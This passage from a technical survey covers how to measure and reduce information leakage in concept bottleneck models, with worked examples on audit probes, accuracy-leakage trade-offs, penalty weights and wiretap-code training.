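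The score is harder to interpret than the ranking. In a hard CBM, for example, one could score either the real numbers in the layer or the zeros and ones that reach the head. The hard models in these experiments did not consistently have a better OIS than networks trained without concepts. A score well above zero can be correct if it is computed on the layer before rounding.

The OIS can also be above zero for rounded values that leak nothing. Suppose a code has ten independent concepts, and each unit gets its concept wrong at random 10% of the time. Each unit then predicts its own concept with an AUC of 0.9, while the true label has an AUC of 1. All the other entries in the two tables match. The OIS is 2 × 0.1 × √10 / 10, or about 0.06. The formula squares the differences, so it counts a unit as impure for predicting its own concept too poorly as well as for predicting another concept too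 well.

Squaring has the same effect on chance errors. An AUC estimated from a limited test set can be too high or too low, but its squared error is never negative, so the errors do not cancel. If every entry in the table has a random error of about 0.02, a flawless code gets an OIS of about 0.04 however many concepts there are.

The OIS can still rank models correctly, with the cleanest first, if every model's score is too high by roughly the same amount. A rank correlation therefore supports using the OIS to compare models, but not treating a particular value as clean.

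The correlations are also weaker evidence than they look. Each involves at most nine models, three of which are the same Minimal CBM with different values of γ. Those three usually have the lowest URR, so they could produce much of the correlation even if the OIS ranked the other models badly. The correlation was lowest on AwA2 (0.66), where all the models leaked very little, and it was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

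The recommendation is still reasonable for choosing γ. The Minimal CBM penalty removes information about other concepts and information about nuisances together, so a fall in the first is a fair sign of a fall in the second. Other methods may reduce one without the other. For example, training a reader to stop units from revealing one another's concepts could bring the OIS to its minimum without removing any information about nuisances outside the concept set.

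Almudévar and colleagues also tried two alternatives that need only the concept labels. Centered kernel alignment, which measures how similar the layer is to the table of concept labels, tracked URR about as well, with absolute correlations between 0.71 and 0.95. A disentanglement score, which measures whether each unit captures at most one concept, was less reliable, with correlations from 0.43 to 0.99.

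### Measuring leakage with two classifiers

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* estimates the conditional quantity directly:

I(Y;Z|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Z,C)

The researchers train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts together with the layer's values. Each classifier's average cross-entropy estimates one of the entropies, and the difference is the estimated leakage. In the AND example this gives 0.5 bits. The unit carries 1 bit about n, but n affects the answer only when c is 1. Information about a nuisance that never affects the answer, such as the orientation of a scene, would not count as leakage.

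They tested the measure on artificial data, where they could control the leakage. Each example had 500 or 2,500 features. Some features determined the concepts, and the rest leaked into the simulated concept predictions and helped determine the answer, which had five possible values. Moving features from the second group to the first should have reduced the leakage. They tested 30 levels of leakage, with up to 10,000 examples, 50 or 200 concepts, and two amounts of noise.

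The estimates mostly fell as expected, but the results depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, gave the most consistent trend. A neural network with one hidden layer did reasonably well when there was little noise but became erratic when there was more. Estimates from random forests, which also combine decision trees, often hardly changed with the amount of leakage and were frequently negative.

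Conditional mutual information cannot be negative, so a negative estimate is always an error. The researchers attribute these values to noise and to limits of the implementation, and say that they do not undermine the measure. The cause is easy to work out. No classifier reaches the true entropy, so each loss is too high by some amount. If d₁ is the excess for the classifier that receives only the concepts, and d₂ the excess for the one that also receives the layer, then

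estimate = I(Y;Z|C) + d₁ − d₂

If the true leakage is 0.10 bits, d₁ is 0.05 and d₂ is 0.20, the estimate is −0.05 bits. The second classifier has more inputs to learn from, so with little data it can easily have the larger excess.

The opposite error is more serious when claiming that a layer leaks. A poor concepts-only classifier makes d₁ large, so a flawless layer can appear to leak. An imperfect reader gives a lower bound on leakage only when H(Y|C), or H(N|C) for a nuisance, is known exactly, which is almost never the case with 112 concepts. Almudévar and colleagues compute URR from two neural networks in the same way, so small differences in URR should be interpreted with the same caution.

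The experiments show that the measure follows the direction of a change in leakage, but not that it gives the right number of bits, because the researchers checked for a downward trend and had no true values for comparison. The researchers acknowledge that using artificial data limits how far the result applies. In a more realistic test, they trained a soft joint CBM on artificial data and varied λ, the weight of the concept loss. The estimated leakage fell as λ rose.

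Leakage can result from a low λ, an incomplete concept list, or a head too simple to compute the answer from the concepts. Each cause needs a different repair. A designer cannot identify the cause from a single leakage score, but can do so by changing one of these factors at a time.

### Measuring what the decision uses

All the information measures so far describe what a layer contains. In *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025) instead examine the decision. They call it leakage when relevant information does not support a decision, and they measure it with Irrelevant Concept Contribution (ICC).

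Suppose a model identifies a photograph as a gull using a linear head that adds up the contributions of its concepts. If "white belly" contributes 3 to the gull's score and "has fur" contributes 2, much of the decision depends on a concept that should be irrelevant to gulls. The "has fur" value presumably carries other information. Schoen and colleagues used the metric to compare bottleneck designs, training strategies and decision processes. They report that models can match the best image classifiers on commonly used datasets while using only relevant concepts that contribute positively to the decision.

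This approach suits an overseer who reads the model's explanations, because it finds the entries that make no sense. It can be hard to judge which concepts are relevant to which answers, as the approach requires. In medicine, for example, an unexpected sign may turn out to be relevant. The approach also cannot show that a relevant concept carries no other information. In the AND example, the only concept is relevant to the answer, but its decimals leak information. The approach doesn't help a hospital that wants to share its representations either, because a layer can contain a patient's sex even if no decision depends on it.

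### Why absence depends on the reader

Mutual information sets the strictest standard. If I(Z;N|C) is exactly zero, no reader can learn anything about the nuisance from the layer beyond what the concepts reveal. But trained networks with real-valued outputs will rarely meet this standard. If a unit outputs 1.0000001 for one group of patients and 1.0000000 for another, it carries a full bit about the group. A reader with access to the exact numbers could recover that bit, although rounding to three decimal places or adding a tiny amount of noise would erase it.

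Xu, Zhao and colleagues proposed a more practical standard in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). They measure what a limited set of readers can extract. Call the set V, and let H_V(N|C,Z) be the lowest average loss that any reader in V can achieve when it predicts the nuisance from the concepts and the layer. H_V(N|C) is the same for readers that receive only the concepts. Applied to leakage, the usable information is

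I_V = H_V(N|C) − H_V(N|C,Z)

If V contains every possible reader, this is ordinary conditional mutual information. If V contains only logistic regressions, the leaky AND unit has zero usable information about n, because the best logistic regression gives the unit zero weight. If the regression also receives the product c × z as an input, it can learn to associate n with high outputs when c is 1 and with low outputs when c is 0. The usable information then rises to 1 bit, even though the unit is the same.

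Processing a representation can never increase its mutual information with a nuisance, but it can increase the usable information by making the nuisance easier to extract. Fel and colleagues saw this after they applied LEACE at block 9 of their vision model. Linear probes failed at first but recovered two layers later. A linear probe is much weaker than the rest of the network, so an auditor who tests a middle layer with one can miss information that later layers can use.

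This gives "gone" a usable meaning as long as we specify the readers, since a data broker may be able to recover information that a radiologist cannot. If we only care about the model's own answer, V has to cover everything the later layers could compute. If a hospital publishes its representations, V should include whatever a determined recipient might train, perhaps with more data and better methods than the hospital has.

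A strong reader's success may reflect what it learned during the audit. Hewitt and Liang addressed this problem in 2019 with control tasks. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from a language model's representation. For the control task, they gave each word an arbitrary label, the same one wherever the word appeared, so a probe could do well only by memorising words. They called the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity. If a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 90% on arbitrary labels, its accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about how the model represents grammar.

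The medical equivalent would be to give all of a patient's X-rays the same arbitrary label. If some patients have X-rays in both the training and the test data, a probe can predict sex by recognising individuals. A high score on the arbitrary labels would reveal this.

Selectivity is less helpful for deciding whether information is gone. If a recipient can work out patients' sex by recognising them, the information is still available. An auditor who keeps only highly selective probes will also tend to choose weak ones, which are the most likely to miss a leak. Control tasks help interpret a probe that succeeds, but they are no reason to discard a powerful probe when the claim is that nothing can be found.

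### The limits of estimating mutual information

Estimating mutual information from a large sample could avoid the choice of readers, but the sample's size limits how much information can be reliably established. Suppose an encoder turns each of 10,000 X-rays into a number, and no number appears twice. The encoder may have 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely outputs, in which case its output carries 100 bits about the input, or only 100 million, in which case it carries about 27 bits. Even with only 100 million, a sample of 10,000 contains no repeats about 61% of the time, so the lack of repeats can't reliably distinguish the two cases. A method that has to be reliable for every distribution can therefore never establish more than about 27 bits from such a sample.

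McAllester and Stratos proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2020) that any lower bound on mutual information that holds with high confidence, whatever the distribution, can grow only with the logarithm of the sample size. Doubling the number of X-rays therefore adds at most a constant number of bits to the amount one can certify.

This rules out precise claims about everything a wide layer contains. It matters less for a single yes-or-no nuisance, which can leak at most 1 bit. The difficulty there is certifying that leakage is small, which requires an upper bound. Samples alone can't provide one without some assumption about how the layer stores information, because a layer could hold the nuisance in an encrypted form that no reader could decode with a practical amount of computation. Noise in the layer, as in a Minimal CBM, provides an upper bound because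 the designer knows the noise distribution. For a deterministic layer of real numbers, an auditor can only report which readers failed and how much effort went into them.

### How to audit a layer

An auditor can still learn a lot with ordinary tools. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a layer with 112 concept units reveals a patient's sex. A reasonable audit has seven steps.

1. Fix the claim. The auditor writes down which nuisance must be absent, which values the recipient will see (exact, noisy or rounded) and how large a leak is tolerable. A test of the noisy values does not cover the noise-free ones.

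2. Divide the data by patient. The encoder is frozen, and none of the audit's patients should have appeared in its training data. The auditor trains probes on one group of patients, chooses their settings on a second and computes the results on a third. If the same patient appears in two groups, a probe can succeed by recognising the person.

3. Compute a baseline from the true concepts. Some concepts legitimately predict sex, so the comparison is between a probe that receives only the true concepts and a probe that receives the concepts and the layer. Both need the same amount of tuning, since a neglected baseline creates leakage on paper. The second probe should also be free to ignore the layer. If it does worse than the baseline on the second group of patients, the auditor can use the baseline's predictions and record no detected leakage.

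4. Train fresh probes of increasing capacity. A sensible order is logistic regression, logistic regression with products of inputs, boosted trees, a small neural network and a larger one. The auditor stops when more capacity and more data no longer help. The following results are invented, with losses in bits.

| Probe | Loss from concepts | Loss from concepts and layer |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.96 |
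| Boosted trees | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Small neural network | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Larger neural network | 0.95 | 0.84 |

The fair comparison uses the best loss in each column and gives 0.11 bits of detected leakage. An auditor who stopped at logistic regression would have reported no leakage.

5. Test groups of units as well as single ones. Suppose the decimals of three units encode the random bits a and b and a third bit that is 1 when an odd number of a, b and n are 1. Any one of these units reveals nothing about n, and neither does any pair, but the three together determine it. CUB's 112 units form 227,920 groups of three, too many to test separately. The auditor can probe the whole layer, the units for related concepts and a random selection of other groups. The smaller groups are worth testing even though the whole layer contains them, because a probe with limited data may miss a pattern among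 112 inputs that it would find among three. They also help to locate the leak.

6. Repeat the work with different random seeds. Retraining the probes on the same encoder shows how much the result depends on the probe. Retraining the encoder shows whether the method removes the nuisance reliably or succeeded once by luck. The second kind of repetition costs more, and a claim about a training method needs it. For a claim about one released model, the first is enough.

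7. Check what the audit can detect. The auditor first shuffles the patients' sexes among people with the same concept values, which leaves the baseline intact and breaks any further link with the layer. Whatever leakage the audit then reports is its false-alarm level. Next, the auditor plants small leaks of known size in a copy of the layer. Some should be simple shifts in one unit, and others should have the form of the AND leak, which linear probes miss. Sample size sets a floor here. With 2,500 test patients and a nuisance that is otherwise a coin toss, a probe's accuracy has a standard error of one percentage point, so a true accuracy of 51% would be hard to distinguish from guessing. If the audit misses planted leaks of 0.02 bits, its failure to find a real one says nothing about leaks of that size.

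## Does removing leakage have to cost accuracy?

An audit that misses leaks of 0.02 bits may not be strict enough, because a leak that small can raise accuracy considerably. In the AND example, where the answer is 1 only if the concept c and the nuisance n are both 1, the right 0.02-bit leak raises accuracy from 75% to almost 81%, and removing it brings accuracy back to 75%.

Researchers disagree about whether removing leakage must reduce accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a model without extra information cannot be accurate, because real concept sets are nearly always incomplete. By contrast, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports that penalising information in the concept layer usually made models more accurate.

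### The limit on a code without leakage

Suppose a code has no leakage, so I(Z;X|C) = 0. Among inputs with the same concept values, the code's output then has the same distribution whatever the input is. The task head cannot tell these inputs apart, so it can do no better than give all of them their most common answer:

accuracy ≤ Σ p(c) · max p(y|c)

The sum is over the concept values c, and the maximum is over the possible answers y. In the AND example, this gives 75%. A larger network or more data can't raise this limit.

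If the input determines the answer, the highest possible accuracy without leakage is 100% if and only if the concepts also determine the answer. Otherwise, some inputs have the same concept values but different answers, and a model without leakage must get some of them wrong.

Incomplete concepts may not reduce accuracy if the input itself leaves the answer uncertain. Suppose that, among X-rays showing a bone spur, a disease is present in 90% of the bright ones and 60% of the dark ones. The best guess is "present" for both, so giving the head the brightness would improve its probabilities but not its accuracy.

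The limit applies only when the answer depends on the code alone. A side channel can carry n separately. Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding one to their Minimal CBMs in future work. The limit can't explain Steerling-8B's below-average benchmark scores, because the model's output layer can use the discovered concepts and the residual.

### How accuracy rises with leakage

The cheapest useful leak in the AND example reveals n only when c is 1, because the answer is 0 in all other cases. Let D be the share of cases with c = 1 in which the code indicates the wrong value of n. Then

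accuracy = 1 − D/2

leakage = (1 − h(D))/2 bits

where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D) is the binary entropy. Shannon's rate–distortion theory implies that no other code reaches the same accuracy with less leakage.

| Error rate D | Accuracy | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75% | 0 bits |
| 0.40 | 80% | 0.015 bits |
| 0.11 | 94.5% | 0.25 bits |
| 0 | 100% | 0.5 bits |

The first bits of leakage raise accuracy far more than the last. Raising accuracy from 75% to 76% takes about 0.0006 bits, while raising it from 99% to 100% takes 0.07 bits, more than 100 times as much. On a graph of accuracy against leakage, the curve is vertical at zero leakage.

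Because of this vertical start, a designer who minimises the error rate plus γ times the leakage never removes the leakage completely, however large γ is. The best error rate is D = 1/(1 + 2^(1/γ)), which is always below 0.5. With γ = 1, accuracy is 83.3% and leakage is 0.04 bits. With γ = 10, accuracy is 75.9% and leakage is 0.0004 bits.

However, networks usually train on cross-entropy, and the trade-off is then a straight line because each leaked bit reduces the loss by one bit. With D = 0.4, for example, the head is right in 60% of the cases with c = 1 instead of 50%, but its cross-entropy in those cases falls by only 0.029 bits, which is exactly the amount of information leaked in them. The threshold is γ = 1, the same as for the Minimal CBM penalty. Zero leakage is best when γ is above 1, and leaking the full 0.5 bits is best when γ is below 1.

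A similar relationship holds for other tasks. If the code carries ℓ bits about the answer beyond what the concepts provide, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the gain in accuracy:

gain ≤ √(ℓ · ln 2 / 2)

A leak of 0.02 bits can therefore add at most 8.3 percentage points to accuracy on any task. To guarantee a gain of less than one point from this formula alone, a designer would have to show that the leak is below about 0.0003 bits.

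### What theory says about accuracy and invariance

Zhao and Gordon proved a related limit in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019). If a representation has the same distribution in two groups, such as men and women, a head that reads it must give positive answers equally often in both.

Suppose 30% of men and 70% of women have a disease, and the head gives a positive answer to a share p of each group. It must be wrong for at least |p − 0.3| of the men and |p − 0.7| of the women. These two error rates add up to at least 0.4 for any p, which is the difference between the two groups' disease rates.

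Removing leakage does not have to reduce accuracy. If a concept such as "bone spur" fully determines the diagnosis, a flawless code for it has zero leakage and allows perfect accuracy. The code still carries some information about the patient's sex, because bone spurs are more common in one sex, but this is not leakage because the concept accounts for all of that information.

The same argument does apply to people who share a concept value. In the AND example, when c is 1, the answer is always 0 for n = 0 and always 1 for n = 1. If a head cannot tell these two groups apart, its error rates on them must add up to at least 1, so it is wrong in half of these cases. Cases with c = 1 make up half the data, so accuracy is again limited to 75%.

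In *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2022), Zhao, Dan and colleagues extended the theory by mapping the combinations of accuracy and invariance that a representation can reach, exactly for regression and with bounds for classification. Their results also concern all the information about the nuisance, including what the concepts legitimately reveal, so they can overstate how much accuracy is lost by removing leakage from a prescribed code. In practice, Parikh and colleagues found that matching groups overall reduced the AUC much more than matching people who shared a correct answer.

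### Why two papers from 2026 seem to disagree

In Almudévar and colleagues' experiments, accuracy generally fell as the penalty grew, but most models in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* became more accurate with a penalty. Both results can be true because the experiments differed in several ways.

One important difference is how much the concepts reveal about the answer. Almudévar and colleagues deliberately withheld relevant properties to look for leaks. On Shapes3D, the network had to name an object's shape, but the concepts left out the floor and wall colours, which helped determine the shape in the selected images. On AwA2, the concepts covered only 20 of the 85 animal attributes. By contrast, the main CUB experiments in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* used the usual 112 bird concepts, which Havasi and colleagues treated as a complete set. If the concepts determine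 the species, removing leakage does not have to reduce accuracy.

The models in that paper were also far from any such limit. Even after 1,000 epochs of training, the most accurate model with a penalty identified 81.0% of the birds, while an ordinary network had an accuracy of 91.9%. The images contained enough information to do better, so accuracy could have improved without a leak.

The penalties also differed. The Minimal CBM penalty penalizes leakage itself, while the other penalizes all the information in the layer and, at the strength used, can leave a useful leak in place. The penalty weights cannot be compared directly because they multiply different quantities.

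Regularisation probably explains some of the gains. CUB has about 24 training photographs per species, so a network can easily mistake coincidences for useful clues. Suppose it learns to tell two species apart from 48 photographs, each with 100 irrelevant yes-or-no details that are as random as coin tosses. By chance, about three of those details will predict the species correctly in at least two thirds of the photographs. A network that relies on them will do worse on new photographs, and a penalty or added noise can discourage it from doing so.

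Longer training raised accuracy more than the penalties did. Without a penalty, the soft joint model in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reached 70.8% accuracy after 100 epochs and 79.5% after 1,000. The two penalties added 1.8 and 1.9 percentage points after 100 epochs, and 1.1 and 1.5 points after 1,000. Accuracy hardly changed with the strength of the penalty.

Almudévar and colleagues' weakest penalty raised accuracy on CUB from 77.6% to 78.3%, although the difference is about as large as the variation between runs. Their strongest penalty reduced it to 73.5%. Concept accuracy also fell slightly, from 96.3% to 95.8%, so damage to the code may have caused part of the loss.

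A fair comparison would test both penalties on the same incomplete concept set and compare accuracy at equal measured leakage. Neither could exceed the accuracy limit without leaking, but one might get closer to it.

### Weighted sums and the solutions they miss

Most methods in this field minimise a weighted sum of a task loss and a penalty. A designer can train several models with different penalty weights and plot their accuracy against their leakage. The models worth considering form the Pareto front. A model is on the front if no other model is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

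Testing only a few values of the weight γ can miss most of the trade-off between accuracy and leakage. On Shapes3D, the Minimal CBM had 100% accuracy with γ = 1, and its uncertainty reduction ratio (URR) for the nuisances was 2.5%. With γ = 3, the URR fell to 0.2%, but accuracy fell to 32.2%. A designer willing to accept 90% accuracy would have to try values in between.

Even a fine sweep of γ can miss part of the front. When the trade-off is a straight line, as it is for cross-entropy in the AND example, the best solution jumps from full leakage to none as γ passes 1, and no weight reliably leads to a point in the middle. *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2019) shows that when the input determines the answer, varying the weight in the ordinary information bottleneck cannot trace the whole front either.

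Their remedy is to square the information term. If ℓ is the leakage in bits, the loss in the AND example becomes

0.5 − ℓ + γℓ²

For γ of at least 1, the minimum is at ℓ = 1/(2γ). With γ = 2, the network leaks 0.25 bits and is right 94.5% of the time. With γ = 5, it leaks 0.1 bits and is right about 88% of the time. The squared penalty can reach every level of leakage up to 0.5 bits except zero.

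Weighted sums also miss solutions where the front bends the wrong way. Suppose a designer can train only three models:

| Model | Error rate | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0.5 bits |
| B | 18% | 0.2 bits |
| C | 25% | 0 bits |

If one bit of leakage counts as γ percentage points of error, B has a lower total than C only when γ is below 35, and a lower total than A only when γ is above 60. B therefore never has the lowest total of the three, although it is the most accurate of them when leakage must not exceed 0.2 bits. Using A for a random 40% of patients and C for the rest would average 0.2 bits with an error rate of only 15%. But the patients assigned to A would be subject to its full leakage, which a hospital might not accept.

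Das and Dennis described this weakness of weighted sums in 1997. They also pointed out that evenly spaced weights can produce very unevenly spaced solutions, as happened on Shapes3D.

Each point in a sweep normally requires a full training run. *Learning the Pareto Front with Hypernetworks* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2021) shows how to train one network to produce the weights of another for any chosen balance between the losses, so the designer can explore the front after a single training run. The designer should still measure the leakage of the model they choose.

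### How a small loss limits leakage

A large weight cannot always remove a leak, but it can limit its size. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, prove a simple bound for a loss with several terms. If none of the other terms can be negative, the weighted leakage term can't exceed the total loss, so

leakage ≤ total loss / weight

For example, a total loss of 0.2 and a weight of 10 limit the leakage to 0.02.

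This helps a designer choose a weight before training. In the AND example, a network without leakage can reach a total cross-entropy of 0.5 bits whatever the weight is. The best network can't have a higher total, so its leakage is at most 0.5 divided by the weight. A weight of 50 therefore guarantees at most 0.01 bits of leakage if training succeeds. This bound is very cautious, since any weight above 1 would remove the leak entirely.

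The bound applies only to the quantity penalized in the loss. For Farzam and colleagues, that quantity is the average squared inner product of two vectors over a batch, which can be zero even when the vectors carry the same information. With the Minimal CBM penalty, the same reasoning limits the information in the noisy layer, because that penalty is an upper bound on leakage. The reasoning fails for adversarial training, because the total loss subtracts the reader's loss.

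### Setting a target in bits

A designer who knows how much leakage is acceptable can make that amount a constraint:

minimise the task loss, subject to ℓ ≤ τ

Here τ is the largest acceptable leakage. A common way to enforce the constraint is to adjust the weight during training, in which case the weight is called a Lagrange multiplier. It rises while leakage is above τ and falls while leakage is below τ.

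Research on secret communication provides a working example. In a wiretap channel, Alice sends a message to Bob while Eve listens to a noisy version of the same signal. The code must let Bob read the message while telling Eve as little as possible. Zhou, Devroye and Günlü (2025), in *Feedback Lunch*, trained neural networks to produce such codes, using the loss

L_Bob + β(ℓ − τ)

L_Bob is the cross-entropy of Bob's decoder, ℓ is Eve's information about the message in bits, and β is the multiplier. They update β with the rule

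β ← max(0, β + η(ℓ − τ))

starting from β = 0, with η = 0.01. If Eve has 2.57 bits and the target is 1 bit, each update raises β by 0.0157. After 100 updates with no improvement, β would be 1.57, and training would favour secrecy much more strongly.

Zhou and colleagues' main test used three-bit messages and six transmissions, with Bob and Eve receiving equally strong signals. Alice received noiseless feedback on what had arrived. With ordinary training, 2.57 of the 3 bits leaked to Eve. They then set leakage targets between 1.0 and 2.4 bits and found that the target effectively controlled the leakage. Stricter targets caused more errors for Bob. With a target of 1 bit, the encoder gave two of the eight messages overlapping signals in the first transmission, so Eve couldn't tell them apart from that transmission.

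How reliably a constraint limits leakage depends on how accurately the leakage is estimated. Zhou and colleagues estimated Eve's information with neural networks and used the highest of three estimates. They also tried CLUB, a method intended to give an upper bound, but found it inaccurate because it often reported more than the 3 bits in the message. Eve could therefore learn more than the target allows even when the estimate meets it.

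Multipliers can also oscillate. In the AND example with cross-entropy and a target of 0.25 bits, the best network leaks too much when β is below 1 and nothing when β is above 1, so training may alternate between the two. Zhou and colleagues reduce η if the leakage estimate oscillates strongly. Squaring the leakage term would give the network a stable solution between these extremes.

A second way to reduce leakage is to mix random bits into the message. In a test with the same signal strength but no leakage constraint, Eve got 1.69 bits of information when one random bit was used, and Bob's error rate was about 0.005%. Two random bits reduced Eve's information to 0.80 bits but raised Bob's error rate to 2.2%.

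Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Wiretap Code Design*, explain why randomness helps. If M is the message, R the random bits, S the transmitted codeword and E what Eve receives, then

I(M;E) = I(S;E) − H(R) + H(R|M,E)

Suppose Eve receives 3 bits about the codeword, which includes 2 random bits. If she could work out both random bits once she knew the message, the last term would be zero and she would have only 1 bit about the message, because the random bits would take up the other 2. Replacing I(S;E) with the most that Eve's channel could carry, and estimating the last term with a neural network, gives an upper bound that training can reduce.

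Zhang and colleagues consider an eavesdropper with the best possible decoder, and they give their leakage terms fixed weights instead of setting a target in bits. One of these terms is based on CLUB, which is designed as an upper bound on mutual information. An estimate that is consistently too high can still work as a penalty if it falls when leakage falls, but it is a poor choice for enforcing a target in bits.

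### Conflicting gradients and staged training

The task loss and the leakage penalty can push the encoder in opposite directions. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), Yu, Kumar and colleagues proposed that when the gradients of two losses conflict, the part of each that points against the other be removed.

Suppose the gradient of the task loss is (4, 0) and that of the penalty is (−1, 1). Their sum is (3, 1), and a small step against it would reduce the task loss but increase the penalty. Gradient surgery changes the two gradients to (2, 2) and (0, 1), whose sum is (2, 3). A small step against this sum would reduce both the task loss and the penalty.

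Gradient surgery helps only while both losses can still improve. On the Pareto front, reducing one loss must increase the other, so the two gradients typically point in exactly opposite directions. Gradient surgery then cancels both, and training stops. The method can help a network reach the front, but it doesn't determine how much leakage is acceptable or raise the accuracy limit.

Complicated methods of this kind may not be necessary. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues found in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) that adding the losses together, with ordinary regularisation, performed as well as or better than specialised methods. They also suggested that those methods work partly as regularisation. However, their experiments trained networks on several useful tasks together, not on a task that competes with a leakage penalty.

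Another approach is to train in stages. Zhou and colleagues first train the encoder and decoder for accuracy alone. They then continue updating these networks, pausing every 50 batches to retrain the leakage estimator. Without this retraining, the encoder could change its signals until the estimate was low but wrong.

Zhang and colleagues train in three stages. They first train the networks that extract and interpret the content, without noise. They then freeze those networks and train the ones that send and receive the content. Only in the third stage do they add the leakage terms and alternate between updating the communication networks and the estimators. They use the earlier stages because alternating updates can be unstable, and rounding the signals to zeros and ones makes the gradients less accurate.

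### Choosing a weight without nuisance labels

To enforce a limit on leakage in bits, designers must measure the leakage, but they often have no labels for the nuisances. Without these labels, they can still rank models by the oracle impurity score, which Almudévar and colleagues recommend for choosing γ, but they cannot use it to check whether a model meets a target in bits.

The accuracy limit provides another check for leakage. The designer trains a head on the true concepts and measures its accuracy on new data. If the full model is more accurate than this head, its code must carry extra information about the answer. By Pinsker's inequality, an accuracy advantage of a, written as a fraction, requires a leak of at least 2a²/ln 2 bits. If the true concepts allow 75% accuracy and the model reaches 85%, it leaks at least 0.029 bits about the answer.

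This check needs a well-trained comparison head, because a poor one would make a clean model appear to leak. Even with a well-trained head, a model below the limit may still leak, either because the extra information is irrelevant to the answer or because concept errors cancel out its benefit.

The best weight also depends on how people will use the model. When Almudévar and colleagues corrected concepts on CIFAR-10 and CUB, low and medium penalties gave the best results overall, especially when some concepts remained uncorrected. The first corrections helped about as much at any penalty strength, and stronger penalties helped more only when many concepts were corrected. A moderate penalty may therefore be better for a radiologist who will check only a few signs, while a hospital that plans to share the layer may have to accept a larger loss of accuracy.
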